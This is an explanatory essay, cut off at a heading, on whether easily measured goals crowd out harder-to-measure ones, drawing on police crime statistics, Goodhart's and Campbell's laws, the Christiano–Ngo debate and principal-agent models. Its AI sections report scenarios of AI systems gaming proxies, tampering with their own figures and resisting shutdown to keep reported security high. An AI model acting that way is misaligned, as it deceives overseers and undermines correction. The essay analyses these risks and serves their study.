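# Do easily measured goals outcompete harder-to-measure goals in organisations?

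## Measured goals, unmeasured goals and what counts as winning

Organisations can measure progress towards some goals within weeks by counting accounts opened, papers published or tests passed, but they cannot measure trust, truth or safety this way. Social scientists, economists and, more recently, AI researchers have disagreed about what happens when the two kinds of goal compete. Some argue that the easily measured goals crowd out the others because they bring quicker and surer rewards. Others argue that an organisation that neglects its purpose eventually suffers, however good its figures look.

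A goal is a state of affairs that an organisation exists to bring about. A measure is a quantity that somebody records, and it becomes a proxy when people use it in place of the goal it should track. A police force's goal, for example, is public safety, or at least less crime, and its usual measure is the number of crimes that victims report and officers record. Cutting reported crime is a measured goal, meaning that people can count how far it has been achieved soon, cheaply and without much dispute, whereas safety is a hard-to-measure goal.

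### What makes a goal hard to measure

Delay makes some goals hard to measure. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes outcomes that arrive too late for any evaluator to capture, and intermediate results whose relation to the final outcomes is poorly understood. The historian Jerry Muller, who wrote *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), gives the example of the intelligence analysts who located Osama bin Laden. They worked on the problem for years, and their measured productivity would have been zero in every month before the last. Similarly, if a police force keeps fourteen-year-olds out of gangs, the burglaries it prevents would have happened some years later.

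It is also hard to assign credit when a result has several causes. During his 1968 campaign, Richard Nixon proposed Washington, D.C. as a national laboratory for his crime policies, and Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, examined what followed. The police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 by September 1970. A drug treatment programme grew from 10 patients to more than 2,300 in a year, and high-intensity street lighting spread. Recorded crime then fell. Because so much changed at once, and mostly gradually, nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to the police.

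People may also disagree about what the goal consists of. The FBI's Crime Index, the headline figure of the period, added up offences in seven categories without weighting them, so a murder counted the same as a $50 theft, and embezzling a million dollars did not count. Weighting crimes by seriousness would have helped, but Seidman and Couzens doubted that everyone would ever agree on the weights. The problem is worse in education, where Manheim lists fitness for the job market, life satisfaction, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the possible aims. These aims often conflict.

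### Two ways to lower a crime count

Seidman and Couzens follow a crime through seven stages on its way into the published statistics. Somebody has to notice the event and tell the police. An officer has to treat it as a crime and describe it, a superior may revise the description, and the police then choose one of the FBI's categories for it. In compressed form:

R = C × p × q

Here R is the published count, C the number of crimes, p the share of crimes that victims report, and q the share of those reports that the police record in a category included in that count. A police force's job is to lower C, but it can also lower R by lowering p or q.

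The national survey that Seidman and Couzens cite found that about two-thirds of burglaries were not reported to the police. An imaginary district with 1,000 burglaries a year, where victims report a third and officers record every report, would have a count of 333. If the police prevent a tenth of the burglaries, the count drops to 300. It also drops to 300 if they prevent none but make reporting so tedious that only 30 per cent of victims do it. If they prevent a tenth and also win enough trust that 40 per cent of victims report, the count rises to 360, so the police look worst when they have both reduced burglary and gained trust. Something similar happened in Chicago, where recorded larcenies rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000 after a reforming chief changed how crimes were recorded.

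Jerry Wilson became Washington's police chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace any commander who could not reduce crime in his area. Index crimes in the city fell from 62,229 in 1969 to 59,311 in 1970. A newspaper reporter, Patrick Collins, then checked individual theft records and found property that the police had valued at roughly $49, just below the threshold for including a theft in the Index. In some of these cases, insurers had paid the victim several hundred dollars more. The police replied that valuing stolen goods is guesswork and that there had always been errors.

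Seidman and Couzens asked whether the errors had *changed*. Inflation should push a growing share of thefts over $50, and in other large American cities the share did generally grow. In Washington it grew until 1969 and then dropped sharply. The monthly counts of thefts above and below the line had moved roughly in parallel since 1962, but stopped doing so after Wilson took over. The police said that officers used to leave petty thefts in station-house complaint books, and that the count of small thefts rose because Wilson had abolished the books. But the pattern remained when Seidman and Couzens excluded all thefts under $5.

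They concluded that downgrading accounted for at least part of the decline. They admit a technical weakness in their regressions, whose errors appear to be correlated from month to month, and their method cannot measure how large that part was. Their table allows a rough guess. Thefts of $50 or more, the easiest offence to downgrade, make up 2,094 of the net fall of 2,918 Index crimes in 1970, or about seven-tenths. But recorded murders, which are hard to disguise as another offence, also fell, from 287 to 221. The force was probably preventing some crimes and mislabelling others.

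Gaming a measure means improving it by means that do not serve, or that harm, the goal behind it. A commander who asks for street lights only to improve his figures is pursuing the measure but not gaming it, because fewer people get robbed. He would be gaming it if, with the same motive, he had his officers value every stolen bicycle at $49. Muller also distinguishes gaming from what he calls goal displacement, in which people satisfy the measure in ways that harm goals nobody measures. For example, a force that moves its detectives from fraud to burglary may lower the Index honestly but leave victims of fraud worse off.

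The border is not always clear. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors whose fees depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Most observers thought this scandalous, but people still disagreed years later about whether the contractors could properly have drilled pupils on *similar* questions from other tests.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

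The best-known statement about rewarded measures is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart did not write that sentence. In 1975, as an economist at the Bank of England writing about monetary policy, he claimed that a pattern economists find in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had in mind a mechanism specific to finance. If a central bank bases its policy on a particular definition of money, banks can devise new kinds of asset that fall outside that definition (McIntyre, 2000).

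The popular sentence comes from a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities. The credit is partly Keith Hoskin's, because she was following him. He had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, has a good claim to have described the problem before any of them. Campbell's law, from *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. In *Reforms as experiments* (1969), he had already remarked that most administrators "wisely prefer" to limit evaluations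 to outcomes they can control, and had warned of politically motivated changes in record keeping once officials use records as public indicators. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accept that Campbell arguably has precedence, and add that later writers have used Goodhart's name so loosely that it is no longer clear what it refers to. The usual modern sense of Goodhart's law, and the most useful one, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody rewards people for scoring well on it.

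Goodhart's original claim is about inference, and Campbell's is about conduct. Goodhart argued that a statistical relation that held while nobody used it for control stops holding when the rules change. In the second half of his law, Campbell went further and argued that using an indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, superiors judged police by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many such confessions were false. False confessions would have inflated the clearance rate and made the burglar's sentence too light.

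Neither law is as firm as its name suggests. Campbell called his own evidence predominantly anecdotal, and he pointed to indicators that seemed relatively immune to corruption, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index. He thought the census was relatively immune because little had depended on it for a long time. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census very few. He thought they were right to, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money. In his 2016 Ribbonfarm essay *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, Manheim went further and called Goodhart's original claim false in at least some cases.

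### Three senses of winning

A measured goal can "win" in three different senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, a measured goal wins when it takes effort away from other goals inside one organisation. Police officers, for example, spend more hours on burglary and fewer on fraud or quarrels between neighbours. This can happen without a competitor, and perhaps even without a boss. Manheim noticed it in his own use of Twitter, where he had no particular aim but found himself drawn towards the numbers on the screen. Posting a picture of a quotation raised his "engagement" score, but he later worked out that people were clicking on the picture instead of reading the article he had linked to.

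In a stronger sense, measured goals win when organisations that pursue them outgrow those that do not. This can happen only if several police forces, or several districts of one force, compete for money and posts. It also requires a sponsor who grants the money on the basis of reports. If a city council gives next year's posts to the districts whose counts fell most, the district that won its residents' trust and saw its count rise from 333 to 360 will shrink. A police force with no rival, however, can pursue its measured goal for decades without growing.

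In the widest sense of winning, a measured goal comes to steer a whole society. By 1971 the Attorney General, John Mitchell, was announcing that fear was "being swept from the streets" of some American cities, and public debate about crime relied on the FBI's figures because no others existed. The figures excluded price-fixing, forgery and tax fraud, so those crimes were mostly absent from the debate. Strathern similarly describes audit in universities as having "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits" (*'Improving ratings'*, 1997). This sense of winning also concerns Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who argues that easily measured goals will gain influence as machines get better at pursuing them.

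### Incentive and selection

Measured goals can win in any of these senses through incentives, because people see what brings a reward and do more of it. They can also win through selection, in which whatever scores well stays and grows while the rest shrinks, whether or not anyone intends it. Wilson's reported threat to his commanders involved both. It gave each commander a reason to get his number down, and replacing those who failed would have changed who was in command even if no commander had changed his behaviour.

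Suppose the commanders never hear of the threat. Some run districts that really are safe, and others have sergeants who are careless with complaint forms. If the chief keeps the commanders with the lowest counts, after a few years he will have more of both kinds, and he will have rewarded careless paperwork even though nobody cheated. Selecting for extreme scores on an imperfect measure also selects for whatever else affects the score. Manheim illustrates this with basketball, where taller people tend to be better players, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the tallest.

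The distinction affects which remedies work. Professional pride may stop an officer from understating the value of a stolen bicycle, but it won't help an honest chief whose better record-keeping triples the larceny count if the mayor keeps only chiefs whose numbers fall. Selection can also happen when people leave. Muller thinks that staff with initiative leave organisations run by metrics, with teachers moving to private and charter schools and engineers to small firms, though he offers this as an observation, without figures.

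Selection by numbers isn't harmful in itself. If the districts with the lowest crime counts are mostly the ones that prevented crimes, keeping their commanders is good policy. The case is harder when two police forces each report a tenth fewer burglaries, but one prevented burglaries and the other discouraged people from reporting them. A council that sees only the annual table will give both forces the same praise and the same budget. Their fortunes will differ only if the unreported burglaries affect the second force in some other way, perhaps through insurers' payouts, a reporter with a list of victims, or residents moving away, and only if this happens while the people responsible still have something to lose.

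## The argument that measured goals win, and the reply that reality punishes gaming

In early 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo disagreed about how often organisations suffer for neglecting the goals their figures are meant to measure. Their subject was the future of AI, but much of what they wrote applies to any organisation. The dispute began with an essay Christiano published in March 2019.

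### Christiano's argument

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) starts with the methods people can use to pursue a goal. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and repeat whatever works, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods suit any goal if people can quickly tell whether they have achieved it. Neither helps much with helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. Helping him decide requires someone to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between growing richer on paper and gaining control over resources.

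Christiano thinks that the measured goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann pointed out that people also chase what is easy to measure, especially in organisations, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. A campaign office can test ten leaflets in a month and a computer can test a million messages, but nobody can try a million times to build a good society. Christiano agreed with Baumann that AI need not always favour what is easy to measure, so his prediction depends on how developers build AI.

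Next, the proxies stop tracking the goals. At first, a company's profit roughly tracks what it does for its customers, and a fall in complaints roughly tracks better policing. Christiano expects that companies will eventually make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and that police forces will suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. He does not explain why in detail, but the reasoning is presumably Goodhart's law. As an organisation uses up the easy honest ways of raising a number, the remaining honest ways are harder, and a more powerful search will find the dishonest ones. For a while, people will notice the problems and repair the measures. Later, the repairs will become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people will have to find them by trial and error too, guided by yet another measure.

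Finally, Christiano argues that those who hold back fall behind. He allows that some states may "really put on the brakes", but predicts that they will soon lag economically and militarily. He gives this step one sentence and supports it with no example or figure. Yet his argument depends heavily on it, because if cautious countries or firms could simply wait, measured goals would spread only among the incautious.

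Christiano was describing what would happen if researchers failed to get AI systems to try to do what people want, and he thought they would more likely than not succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Some of his readers doubted that the world he described could last. Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo harms such as click-maximising news feeds, and that people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose nearly everything else. Rohin Shah expected AI to strengthen human reasoning, so that it would not fall behind. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Christiano had described the present. His impression was that society had little ability left to achieve anything that doesn't show up in short-term feedback.

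### Why people might be unable to turn back

A bad measure does limited damage if people can drop it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, described five mechanisms that might prevent them from doing so. One is a collective action problem, in which every organisation would be better off if all stopped using the measure, but each loses by stopping alone. In Clarke's example, a police chief realises that software for predicting crime is biased against people of colour. If she stops using it, recorded crime in her district will probably rise and her career will suffer. Shah questioned the example because people might, on reflection, prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with biased officers. Clarke accepted the point.

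Those who profit from a measure can also lobby to keep it. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the American government in 2019. Others are honestly unsure whether anything has gone wrong, because defenders can point to rising figures while critics may have only a vague sense that life isn't as good as it could be.

Dependence makes it hard to turn back even when people no longer doubt the harm. Clarke imagines researchers finding that using electricity will eventually make the future worse, and expects that people would modify the grid or attack the study, but would not give up electricity. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close, and soon few people would be able to take the work back. Finally, the systems may resist. An AI system that pursues a high reported sense of security has a reason to oppose being switched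 off if that would make people feel less safe. Only this last mechanism is specific to AI, and the other four can also affect a ministry with a bad target.

Clarke's closest historical analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand. The British traded guns and metal tools for Māori land. Each tribe gained by trading, because tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars. But the Māori as a whole lost the land their influence depended on. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. British settlers later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Clarke tells similar stories about fossil fuels and the spread of farming, which arguably made people less healthy but let farming communities outnumber and displace hunter-gatherers.

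These cases show that competition can push people into choices that harm all of them and are hard to reverse. They are much weaker evidence about measurement. A chief who acquired muskets wasn't mistaking a proxy for a goal, since his tribe needed muskets. Clarke also chose cases in which people got stuck, and he recommended that somebody look for cases in which people escaped the same pressures. He called his evidence far from decisive.

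Clarke's police example is closer to the question. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and officers' activity, and the results affect promotion and pay. Clarke reports that it made cities much safer at first, but that officers later misreported crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. At one point New York's official figures showed an 80 per cent fall in crime, while officers put the true fall at about 40 per cent. Clarke's source for this is a podcast, so the numbers are uncertain. If they are roughly right, the police reduced crime substantially but also exaggerated the reduction. The exaggeration became known because people inside a police force can talk. Clarke worries that it would be harder to catch an AI system tampering with its own figures.

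### Ngo's objections

Ngo published his objections in January 2021. He read Christiano as saying that competition would force organisations to hand power to systems that maximise simple measures, but he thought competition was too weak to do this.

Large firms have slack, meaning resources beyond what they need to survive. The biggest technology companies held cash reserves that Ngo put at several hundred billion dollars, so they could afford to ignore a profitable but dangerous method. They also had reasons to avoid it, since governments can punish companies that cause serious harm and already regulate finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller risks. This is a fair description of firms that have already succeeded, but it is less reassuring about how they succeeded or about a small firm with three months' money in the bank.

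Ngo also argued that innovation and exploration drive the economy more than optimising measurable quantities does, and that innovation is very hard to measure. He thought a company might have to optimise every metric if technology stagnated, but he expected AI to open up new kinds of growth. He did think a race to the bottom was plausible in some areas, such as addictive news feeds.

Public institutions seemed to Ngo almost immune to excessive optimisation. Politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, and voters hardly look at the laws their representatives pass. Ngo said he would be glad if public opinion had *any* reasonable ability to change the police or the bureaucracy. But a police force that doesn't respond to crime counts may not respond to crime either, and Ngo's general case against Christiano relies on organisations suffering when they fail.

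Another objection is that a powerful AI system would have to anticipate journalists, surveys, courts and elections to keep complaints down against determined and inventive opponents. Ngo doubted that a narrow system could do this. He argued that a system general enough to manage it could also learn to follow vague instructions, as people do, so its designers would not have to give it a crude target. Christiano replied that the system's motivation is what matters, whatever concepts it can learn. For example, a financial adviser may understand a client's long-term interests and still sell whatever pays the best commission.

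Ngo expected military advantage to depend on a few pivotal technologies, which a country that held back could develop without reorganising its whole society. He thought a race for economic growth might even lead governments to supervise companies more closely. He added that the United States did not seem very worried about falling behind China. Christiano replied that American policy-makers, especially the defence establishment, were very worried.

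After the discussion, Ngo added a note to his post saying that he no longer thought competitive pressure was the argument Christiano had intended, and that he no longer fully endorsed that part of his critique.

### What counts as easily measured

Christiano himself argued, in the comments under Ngo's post, that measured goals are easier to pursue, so the organisations and individuals that succeed tend to be those that pursue them. Such organisations come to control a growing share of resources. He assumed that measured goals would become easier to pursue relative to others, but not that competition would become fiercer.

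This version of the argument applies even to organisations with slack. A rich foundation can spend fifty years trying to make people wiser without any danger of closing. But if it grows at 2 per cent a year, foundations with countable aims that started at the same size and grew at 5 per cent will be more than four times as large after those fifty years. Measured goals would have won by growing faster, though nobody had forced the foundation to do anything.

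Ngo replied that the claim holds only for organisations whose success is determined by people who look at easily measured figures "and not by reality". He argued that a company that trains its staff to hold beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose staff think usefully. A company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth, and one that maximises short-term customer retention will lose its customers later. He granted that when organisations depend on, for example, politicians who look only at metrics, one that improves the metrics will beat one that does what the politicians actually want. But he thought politicians were under little pressure to pursue metrics, so he did not expect the problem to spread far.

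Christiano answered that earning money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are also easily measured goals. In practice firms benefit because these goals are continuous with shorter-term proxies, since this month's profit is part of this decade's profit. He thought charities also seem better at pursuing goals that a bottom-line figure can capture, including the number of donors they attract. He added that measured goals help mainly through "internal coherence / stability". He did not elaborate, but suppose two managers at a charity that delivers mosquito nets disagree about a plan. They can ask which version delivers more nets. Managers trying to strengthen democracy have no such test, so they may not resolve their disagreement before the grant runs out, and their successors may define democracy differently.

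Much of the disagreement depends on how long you measure for, as a made-up example shows. Two telephone companies start with 1,000 customers each. One makes cancelling so tedious that it keeps 95 per cent of its customers in the first year, but they resent it, and after that it keeps only 70 per cent a year. The other lets people leave easily and keeps 90 per cent every year. The first company has more customers after one year (950 against 900) but fewer after two (665 against 810).

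| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that obstructs cancellation | 950 | 665 | 466 |
| Company that lets customers leave | 900 | 810 | 729 |

An investor who sells after a year will prefer the company that obstructs its customers, but one who waits two years will prefer the other company, as Ngo would predict. Every number in the table is a count of customers, though, so Christiano could fairly say that a measured goal won either way. The table also doesn't show whether the customers were better off with a telephone contract at all.

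Ngo accepts that measured goals win among organisations that depend on somebody who sees only reports. He thinks this case is rare because politicians feel little pressure to improve metrics, but many organisations are in this position, and it can arise without that pressure. A minister with no interest in maximising literacy may still divide the education budget according to test scores because they are the information he has, and the schools will then compete on scores.

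Ngo's examples also have a weakness. Bankruptcy and the loss of customers are easy to count once they happen, so his examples show that long-term measures beat short-term ones. They don't show that a company will suffer for neglecting its customers' welfare if the customers never find out or have nowhere else to go.

Christiano concedes at least as much. In his essay, the advantage belonged to goals that people can measure "over short time periods", because trial and error needs quick results. Survival over twenty years isn't such a goal, because although anyone can check at the end whether a firm still exists, the firm can't repeat the twenty years many times and keep what works. By counting survival as easily measured, Christiano makes his claim harder to refute but less informative, since every organisation that has lasted can then count as a victory for a measured goal. He also gives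 up the suggestion that the winners will mostly be organisations that game their measures, since a firm that needs its customers to return for twenty years may have to serve them well.

The rest of Christiano's claim depends on how much good short-term figures help to produce good long-term ones. They help a lot with money, because a firm can invest this year's profit, but little with policing, because fewer recorded burglaries this month do not make it easier to prevent burglaries next year. Coherence may be an advantage in both cases, but Christiano offered no evidence that it is a large one.

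### Measures for training and measures for checking

Ngo also distinguished measures used to train an AI system from those used to check whether the finished system is doing its job. Training applies a measure a huge number of times, so developers need some cheap ones, but they can use much more expensive ones for checking. One participant in the discussion suggested that checks could cost something like 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to study the effects of the most powerful systems. A system trained only on the cheap measures would have had no practice at gaming the expensive ones.

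The distinction also applies to human institutions. Suppose a police chief promotes commanders based on weekly crime counts and commissions a yearly survey of victims. In five years a commander sees about 260 counts but only five surveys, so he will learn to manage the count long before he learns to manage the survey.

Christiano thought the gap was smaller than Ngo did. He argued that people will look for training methods that do well on the checks, because the checks are their best estimate of how well the system is doing. In the police example, the chief would keep replacing her promotion rule until the surveys were good, whether because commanders were preventing crime or because they had found a way to influence the answers. Christiano also argued that easy and difficult measurements differ only in degree, whereas what people really want is something else. He imagined developers who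 train a system on human judgements of its work after one week, check it with judgements after one year, and really care about judgements after a hundred years. The system might pass the one-year check and still go wrong later.

Ngo replied that selection by yearly results is too slow to accomplish much, and that people improve things mainly by deliberate design and by trials that take days or weeks. This seems right as long as the checks are infrequent and no large reward depends on them. But the chief's survey can improve policing only if she acts on it, and once she does, commanders have a reason to game it. How quickly they learn to game it probably matters more than whether they could in principle.

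By the end of their exchange, Ngo said he was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument than when he wrote his post. Christiano said his story was probably unrealistic in a number of ways, and that he wasn't sure he and Ngo would give very different probabilities. They had not settled whether a system rewarded for following instructions learns to follow them or to do whatever gets high ratings, a question better addressed with evidence from AI systems than by argument.

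### Dantzig's diet and hidden failures

In December 2019 another critic had argued against Christiano with an example from the history of computing. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best mix of quantities under a set of constraints. He later tried to optimise his own diet with it and told his wife to feed him whatever the IBM 701 computer prescribed. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

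The critic concluded that people apply a new method widely, quickly notice where it gives absurd answers, and stop using it there, and that this seldom causes much harm. He said decades of computing had not made anyone stop caring about love or justice. He also asked why the early signs of Christiano's scenario weren't visible when companies already used so much machine learning, and why measurability should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large datasets.

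Shah replied that Christiano's scenario concerns a world in which AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and that history offers no real precedent for this. He thought disputes about fairness in AI were an early sign, because nobody can measure the fairness of an algorithm that sorts people. He singled out measurability because he expected machine learning to overcome its other limits. If the lack of precedent means that Dantzig's diet cannot count against the scenario, then most other historical evidence cannot either, yet a theory about organisations ought to fit existing ones.

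Another reader made the stronger point that Dantzig could read his computer's advice before acting on it, whereas an automated system that carries out its own recommendations may do harm before anyone has checked them. It also mattered that Dantzig was going to eat the diet himself. A prison caterer rewarded for serving the cheapest meals that meet a nutritional standard might serve a great many bouillon cubes, and he would stop only if the prisoners could complain to someone with power over his contract.

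In 2022, the AI researcher John Wentworth raised the related problem of hidden failures, which trial and error can't fix because nobody notices them. Dave Lindbergh replied that failing organisations die first. His argument relies on selection, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. A restaurant with a bad cook loses its customers and closes, even if the owner never realises that the cook was the problem.

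Lindbergh's reply works only if the fault harms the organisation itself, and soon enough. A water company with no competitor can neglect its pipes for decades, and a factory that poisons a river may prosper if the people downstream buy nothing from it. An organisation faces a reality test when some event helps or harms it because of what it achieved, regardless of what it reported. Lindbergh is right about organisations that face such tests often, but Wentworth's worry applies to the others.

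### Whether reality tests protect people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from single organisations to whole economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems need human labour and cooperation. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so firms have to produce things that people want. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can be less attentive to their citizens.

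Kulveit and colleagues explain the limits on harmful ideas in the same way. A custom that badly damaged the community practising it tended to disappear when that community lost out to its neighbours. This is Lindbergh's argument applied to cultures. They accept that it held in the past, but fear that competition will stop working in people's favour. If machines do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight the wars, a state could neglect its citizens and still beat its rivals.

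This changes the dispute between Ngo and Christiano. Ngo expected organisations that neglect what matters to suffer for it. But an organisation suffers only for neglecting what it *needs*, and until now it has needed people. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, organisations could neglect people without suffering for it, even if the measures were accurate. GDP could rise because companies really were producing more, while less and less of the output went to people.

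Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competitive pressure, which Christiano said his argument did not need. They argue that firms that keep strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than firms that let AI systems decide, and that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They cite earlier work on how AI could improve business decisions, but the displacement is a forecast. Slack and regulation, which Ngo pointed to, would presumably slow it. On regulation, they answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence the regulators, as tobacco companies did for decades.

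Jan Kulveit was more hopeful in 2019, at least about measurement. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and models of the world, so good enough proxies could capture what people care about. The 2025 argument is consistent with this, because even a perfect measure of human welfare would not help much if the organisations with power had no reason to use it.

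The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their accounts, he says, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, and he thinks these conflicts could slow, reverse or divert the spread of AI. People may also act before the harm arrives. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and the expectation alone of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval.

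Jedlička is right that forecasts of steady decline tend to leave out the people who would object to it. He slightly overstates this, though, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, but argue that all of these would lose their force. A strike has little effect on an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a crowd. Jedlička uses the history of weapons and other technologies to show that people have shaped what they invented, but he offers these analogies mainly as illustrations, and they cannot establish how strong the opposition to AI would be. Much probably depends on timing, because the public can punish neglect by withholding labour and taxes while firms and governments still need them, but may have much less leverage later.

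## Models of effort within an organisation and selection between organisations

Christiano and Ngo argued mostly from examples. Economists and organisation theorists had been modelling the same problem mathematically since at least 1991, and their models help show how large an advantage a measured goal needs before it crowds out other goals. Some models cover one employer and one worker with several tasks, while others cover many organisations that compete for money or survival.

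### Paying for one task out of two

Economists were puzzled that so many people earn fixed wages, since bonuses were expected to make people work harder and employers can often measure at least part of what their workers produce. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by noting that most jobs involve several tasks, and that a bonus for one task affects how much attention a worker gives to the others. Their example was the American controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well. Economists' usual models included only one task, so they could not represent the opponents' objection.

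In the simplest version of the new model, an employer wants a worker to divide his attention between two tasks but can measure only one of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour of work tires him equally on either task. They also assume that he doesn't dislike all work, and is content to work up to some number of hours for a fixed wage. Since he doesn't mind how he divides those hours, he divides them as the employer asks. He needs a further reward to work longer.

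Suppose an employee has two tasks, only one of which is measured. On a fixed wage, he is content to work ten hours and spends five on each task, as asked. If the employer offers a bonus for the measured task, he works twelve hours but spends them all on that task, because every hour on the other would lose him an hour's bonus. Whether the employer gains depends on how the two tasks combine.

| | Fixed wage (5 hours on each task) | Bonus (12 hours on the measured task) |
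|---|---|---|
| Value is the product of the two efforts | 25 | 0 |
| Value is twice the measured effort plus the other | 15 | 24 |

Some work is worthless without its unmeasured part, such as a safety inspection by someone who visits many bridges but doesn't look at them carefully. For such work, Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for the measured part, however small, would draw all the worker's attention away from the unmeasured part and leave the employer with nothing.

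The second row of the table overstates the benefit of the bonus. An employer who values the measured task twice as highly could keep the fixed wage and ask for all ten hours on that task, which would give him 20. The bonus therefore adds only 4, and the employer has to use some of that to compensate the worker for two hours the worker would rather not have worked.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied their result to home remodelling. Contracts for it rarely include a reward for finishing on time, although delays are frequent and can be very disruptive. A homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to measure, and a builder in a hurry may provide less of them. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, presumably because the work is more standardised and the buyer can specify and check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that remodelling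 contracts may instead lack this reward because homeowners change the design so often that a deadline would soon become meaningless.

It is extreme to suppose that the smallest bonus captures all of a worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for a bonus that moves only some of it. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the formula amounts to this:

best bonus = V₁ − d × V₂

Here V₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, V₂ the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and d the time the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour he adds to the measured one. If the values are £20 and £30 and d is half an hour, the best bonus is £5. If d is a full hour, the best bonus is minus £10, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. But d can be negative. A teacher who spends longer on basic reading may find it easier to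 teach her pupils to argue, and then the best bonus is more than £20. Much of the dispute about test scores is about whether d is positive in schools, and how large it is.

An employer can protect the unmeasured task in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker, with a large bonus, and the others to a colleague with weaker incentives. This works only if the tasks are separable, and two doctors probably couldn't divide speed and thoroughness between them when treating the same patient. An employer can also use rules instead of rewards. A firm can let a salesperson on commission run errands during working hours, because she loses commission until she returns, but it has more reason to restrict an official on a fixed salary.

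Another solution is to let the worker own whatever is hard to value. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the company at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee who lets the kitchen decay lowers the value of his own business, a loss that salaried managers mostly don't bear. He therefore has a reason not to neglect the kitchen to raise this month's sales.

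These models don't imply that measured goals generally outcompete unmeasured ones. The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows what he values and bears the loss if a worker neglects it, so he avoids bonuses that would do more harm than good. A measured goal will crowd out the others if he underestimates their value, or if he answers to somebody who sees only the measured goal, in which case he may pay the bonus even though he knows what damage it does.

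Employers can also choose people who care more about the harder-to-measure goals. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers investors who want both profit and social impact but can measure profit better. It shows that these investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because they can then pay her a large bonus for profit without distorting her decisions. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) also recommends selecting such managers, and warns that paying more for the poorly measured activity would only encourage gaming. But the investors would have to identify such a manager, and ambitious candidates will presumably all claim to care about impact.

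### How much distortion costs

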